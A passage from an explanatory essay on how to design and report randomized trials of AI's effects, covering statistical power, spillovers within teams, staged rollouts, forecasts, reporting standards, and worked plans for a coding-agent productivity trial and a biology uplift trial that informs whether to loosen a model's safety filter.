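The difference between the two uplifts, here 10 points, is much harder to estimate than either uplift. Kelly and colleagues advise planning for about four times as many participants as a simple comparison would need. That is enough only if the difference is as large as the average uplift. If it is half that size, the trial would need about 16 times as many participants as the simple comparison. A short course also can't replace months of practice. Researchers could instead compare experienced AI users with beginners, but the two groups may differ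 in other ways too.

### Two-stage randomization

Trials that give AI to only some members of a team can mislead if AI also affects their colleagues. Two-stage randomization, which researchers used for job seekers in France, can measure both the effect on people who get AI and the effect on their colleagues. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) explains that one lottery sets the share of each group that gets the treatment, and another decides who gets it.

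Suppose a company does this with teams of nine developers. The table shows how many tasks an average developer finishes in a week.

| Share of team with AI | Developers with AI | Developers without AI | Whole team | Gain over teams with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0 | 10.0 | – |
| One-third | 12.0 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Two-thirds | 11.5 | 9.0 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| All | 11.0 | – | 11.0 | 1.0 |

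Researchers can calculate two effects from these figures:

Direct effect = output with AI − output without AI, in teams with the same share

Spillover on non-users = their output − output in teams with no AI

The direct effect is 2.5 tasks in both kinds of mixed team. The spillover is −0.5 tasks when a third of the team has AI and −1.0 when two-thirds do, perhaps because non-users have to review their colleagues' extra code. An ordinary trial in a mixed team would measure a gain of 2.5 tasks, but giving AI to everyone raises output by only 1.0 task.

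Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference*, show that this information has a price. The better a design is at measuring spillovers, the worse it is at detecting an average effect. One reason is that members of a team tend to have similar results, so each additional member adds less information to a comparison between teams:

Effective sample = number of people ÷ [1 + (team size − 1) × correlation within teams]

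With a correlation of 0.1 and teams of nine, 360 developers are worth only 200 unrelated people in such a comparison.

*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues that two stages of randomization aren't strictly necessary, because if each person has a separate chance of treatment, the treated share will vary between groups anyway. This works in theory, but the most useful groups may be very rare. If a coin toss decides whether each developer on a nine-person team gets AI, only about one team in 512 will have no users. Ordinary randomization is more practical for pairs or groups of three.

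Both designs usually assume that spillovers stay inside the group. If developers share code across the company, AI also affects teams that don't use it, which biases the comparison. Researchers would then have to randomize larger units, such as offices or companies.

### Staged introductions inside companies

Companies often can't give everyone a new tool at once. If they choose the order by lottery, researchers can compare teams that have it with teams still waiting. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this an underused opportunity, partly because it costs little when the company would have introduced the tool in stages anyway. This design also includes ordinary employees who would never volunteer for an experiment.

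A company that sets the rollout order for practical reasons, such as office location, can still provide useful evidence. But without a lottery, the comparison relies on the same assumption of similar trends as the customer-support study.

Staged introductions have two main weaknesses. The comparison ends when the last team gets the tool, so it can't measure long-term effects. The estimate can also be wrong if researchers compare new users with teams that already have the tool. Suppose AI raises a team's output from 100 to 110 in the first month and to 120 in the second. A team that starts a month later rises from 100 to 110 while the first team rises from 110 to 120. Both gain 10, so the estimated effect is zero even though AI helped both teams. Researchers should compare new users only with teams that haven't started yet.

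### Model versions and rare successes

Developers could guarantee that a model and its safety filters won't change during a trial, and Paskov and colleagues suggest giving researchers secure access to old versions, though this requires the developers' cooperation. A company that will always use the latest model may prefer to let it update during the trial, provided every user gets the update at the same time. Randomly assigning participants to an old or a new model can answer the narrower question of what effect the upgrade has.

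When few people finish a task, researchers can learn more by recording which steps each person completes. A trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who finish. It needs only about 90 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who complete an earlier step.

Researchers should choose these steps before the trial. Otherwise, they could highlight whichever one happens to show a large gain. They must also keep counting completed attempts, because help with an easy step may make little difference to the final result. People interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues described a related trade-off between testing a whole process and studying one part of it closely.

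### Forecasts before the results

Researchers can ask people to predict a trial's result before anyone knows it. Without such forecasts, almost any result can seem obvious afterwards. A finding of no effect is also more informative if experts had expected a large effect, as they did in Active Site's trial. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt set up the Social Science Prediction Platform to collect such forecasts online.

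Forecasts also help show whose judgement to trust about settings that nobody can test. Suppose one person gives an 80% chance that AI will raise success by at least 10 points, and another gives 30%. If it doesn't, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.09. One result could be luck, but a forecaster with low errors across many trials deserves more weight. A good record is still only indirect evidence about attacks, because predicting how students perform in a laboratory may require different knowledge than predicting what attackers will do.

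Decision-makers should make predictions too. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking decision-makers, before a study, what its possible results would imply about the real world. If they would make the same decision whatever the result, the trial may not be worth running.

### Reporting standards

Two recent sets of rules would make trials easier to judge. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It mainly covers tests of models on chemical and biological questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote their rules specifically for randomized trials.

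| | STREAM | Kelly and colleagues' guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Tests of models alone | Trials with human participants |
| Size | 28 criteria | 33 guidelines |
| Purpose | Better reporting | Better design, analysis and reporting |
| Link to decisions | Companies state which results would change their risk rating | Researchers state where a result applies and where it doesn't |
| Sensitive details | An independent body can see them and publish a statement | Researchers disclose what they did and share what they can |

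Kelly and colleagues note that STREAM excludes uplift trials. Its 28 scored criteria do exclude them, but an appendix offers preliminary advice on reporting such trials. For instance, researchers should report how they chose the task, what AI training participants had, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Under STREAM, companies should also report internal disagreements and how long staff had to consider the results before release. Those details would be just as useful in a report on an uplift trial.

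Kelly and colleagues offer a template for stating a result. Active Site's main finding would read roughly as follows, which is much harder to misuse than "AI doesn't help novices": Among novices near Boston, access to unfiltered mid-2025 models changed the share who completed three core laboratory tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points over eight weeks, compared with internet access alone. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applying the result to trained biologists or newer models requires more evidence.

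Kelly and colleagues recommend that new claims about AI's effects meet a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to reduce false alarms. This makes sense for a surprising claim about productivity, but it is more doubtful for safety research, where missing a real danger can be far worse than a false alarm. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual level has only a 50% chance at the stricter one, and restoring the 80% takes about 70% more participants. They also advise treating significance as a matter of degree, which would help with this problem if decision-makers followed the advice.

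Neither set of rules guarantees a good trial. A company can report a badly chosen task in full detail, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following their guidelines improves research.

### Are large trials too slow?

CGD warns that a model may no longer be available by the time its trial ends, and several of the designs above would make trials even slower.

One reply is that large trials can be quick. The one in Sierra Leone took eight weeks, not counting planning and analysis. CGD also suggests a public registry for early results and permanent networks of trial sites, which could start new studies without recruiting partners again. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to persuade more people to work without AI.

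Another reply is that some findings still hold when the model is replaced. If students ignore a tutor unless a teacher opens it, they may do the same with the next version. CGD acknowledges that researchers still need better ways to design trials that remain useful when models change.

These replies are more convincing for schools and companies than for a developer that must decide on a release within weeks. The developer would have to rely on faster tests and use trials to check them. It could also start with strong safeguards and loosen them after a reassuring trial.

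### A plan for a productivity question

Suppose a company with 1,200 developers in 120 teams is deciding whether to buy a new coding agent for all of them. The agent costs as much as 3% of their pay. The target setting is this company over the next year, so the company doesn't need results from other firms.

The company draws lots to give 60 teams the agent in January and the other 60 in July. Everyone keeps the AI tools they already use, because the company is deciding whether to add this agent to them. The company's own trainers run the introductory course, as they would if everyone got the agent. Model updates continue as usual.

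Randomizing whole teams suits this decision better than two-stage randomization, because the company will give the agent to everyone or no one. It also stops developers from holding back tasks, which spoiled METR's second experiment. METR notes that randomizing people instead of tasks gives individuals more reason to refuse, but employees can't easily opt out of a tool their company introduces.

The main outcome is the value of finished work. Managers from other teams score it without knowing who had the agent, and the company also tracks bugs and review time. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 3 percentage points on either side of the estimate if individual output had a standard deviation of 40% of the average, the correlation within teams were 0.1, and earlier records explained three-quarters of the variation.

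If the company plans to buy the agent, an estimated gain of 1% should change its mind, because even the top of the interval would be only slightly above the cost. A gain of 8% would confirm the plan. At 4%, buying would still be the better bet, but the company might negotiate a lower price or extend the trial.

Making half the developers wait also delays any benefit they would get from the tool. If the true gain is 8%, which is 5 percentage points more than the tool's price, a six-month delay for 600 developers loses the equivalent of 15 developers' work for a year. The plan also assumes that teams don't affect one another much, that managers can judge value, and that six months is long enough for people to learn the tool. The first assumption would fail if too much new code overwhelmed a shared testing department.

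### A plan for a dangerous-capability question

Suppose a developer is considering loosening a filter that blocks advanced biology questions. The target setting involves people with laboratory training who want to cause harm and could spend months learning to use the model. In the trial, graduate biologists from several cities stand in for them and attempt a harmless procedure of similar difficulty.

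Researchers randomly assign participants to three groups. The first takes a short course and has the internet without AI. The second takes the same course and has the unfiltered model. The third has the same model after several weeks of practice on unrelated tasks. The third group matters most for this decision, because an attacker can also practise. The developer keeps the model fixed, assessors score the samples without knowing who had AI, and the researchers record each step as well as the final result. An independent body reviews any details that are too sensitive to publish.

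Before the trial, the developer has to decide how much uplift it could tolerate, given how many trained people might attempt an attack. Suppose the limit is 20 percentage points, and 40% of the control group succeed. If AI has no effect, a trial with about 95 people in each group has an 80% chance of ruling out a gain that large. At Active Site's cost per participant, the three groups would cost about $3.5 million. Ruling out a gain of 10 points would take about 380 people in each group and cost about $14 million. Trained biologists would probably cost more than Active Site's students.

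The developer keeps the filter unless the top of the confidence interval for the practised group is below 20 points. A result clearly above zero would give the developer a reason to tighten access, for example by not releasing a downloadable version. If the interval runs from −5 to 25, nothing changes. Forecasters could estimate the chance of such an inconclusive result before the trial, and if it is very high, the developer should pay for a larger trial or spend the money on safeguards.

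Even a reassuring result relies on the assumptions that AI helps the volunteers about as much as it would help attackers, and that the harmless procedure has the same main obstacles as the dangerous one. The trial can't test either assumption. The result also applies only to the model in the trial, so the developer should put the filter back for any new model that does much better on the steps where the volunteers failed, and keep it on until another trial is complete.
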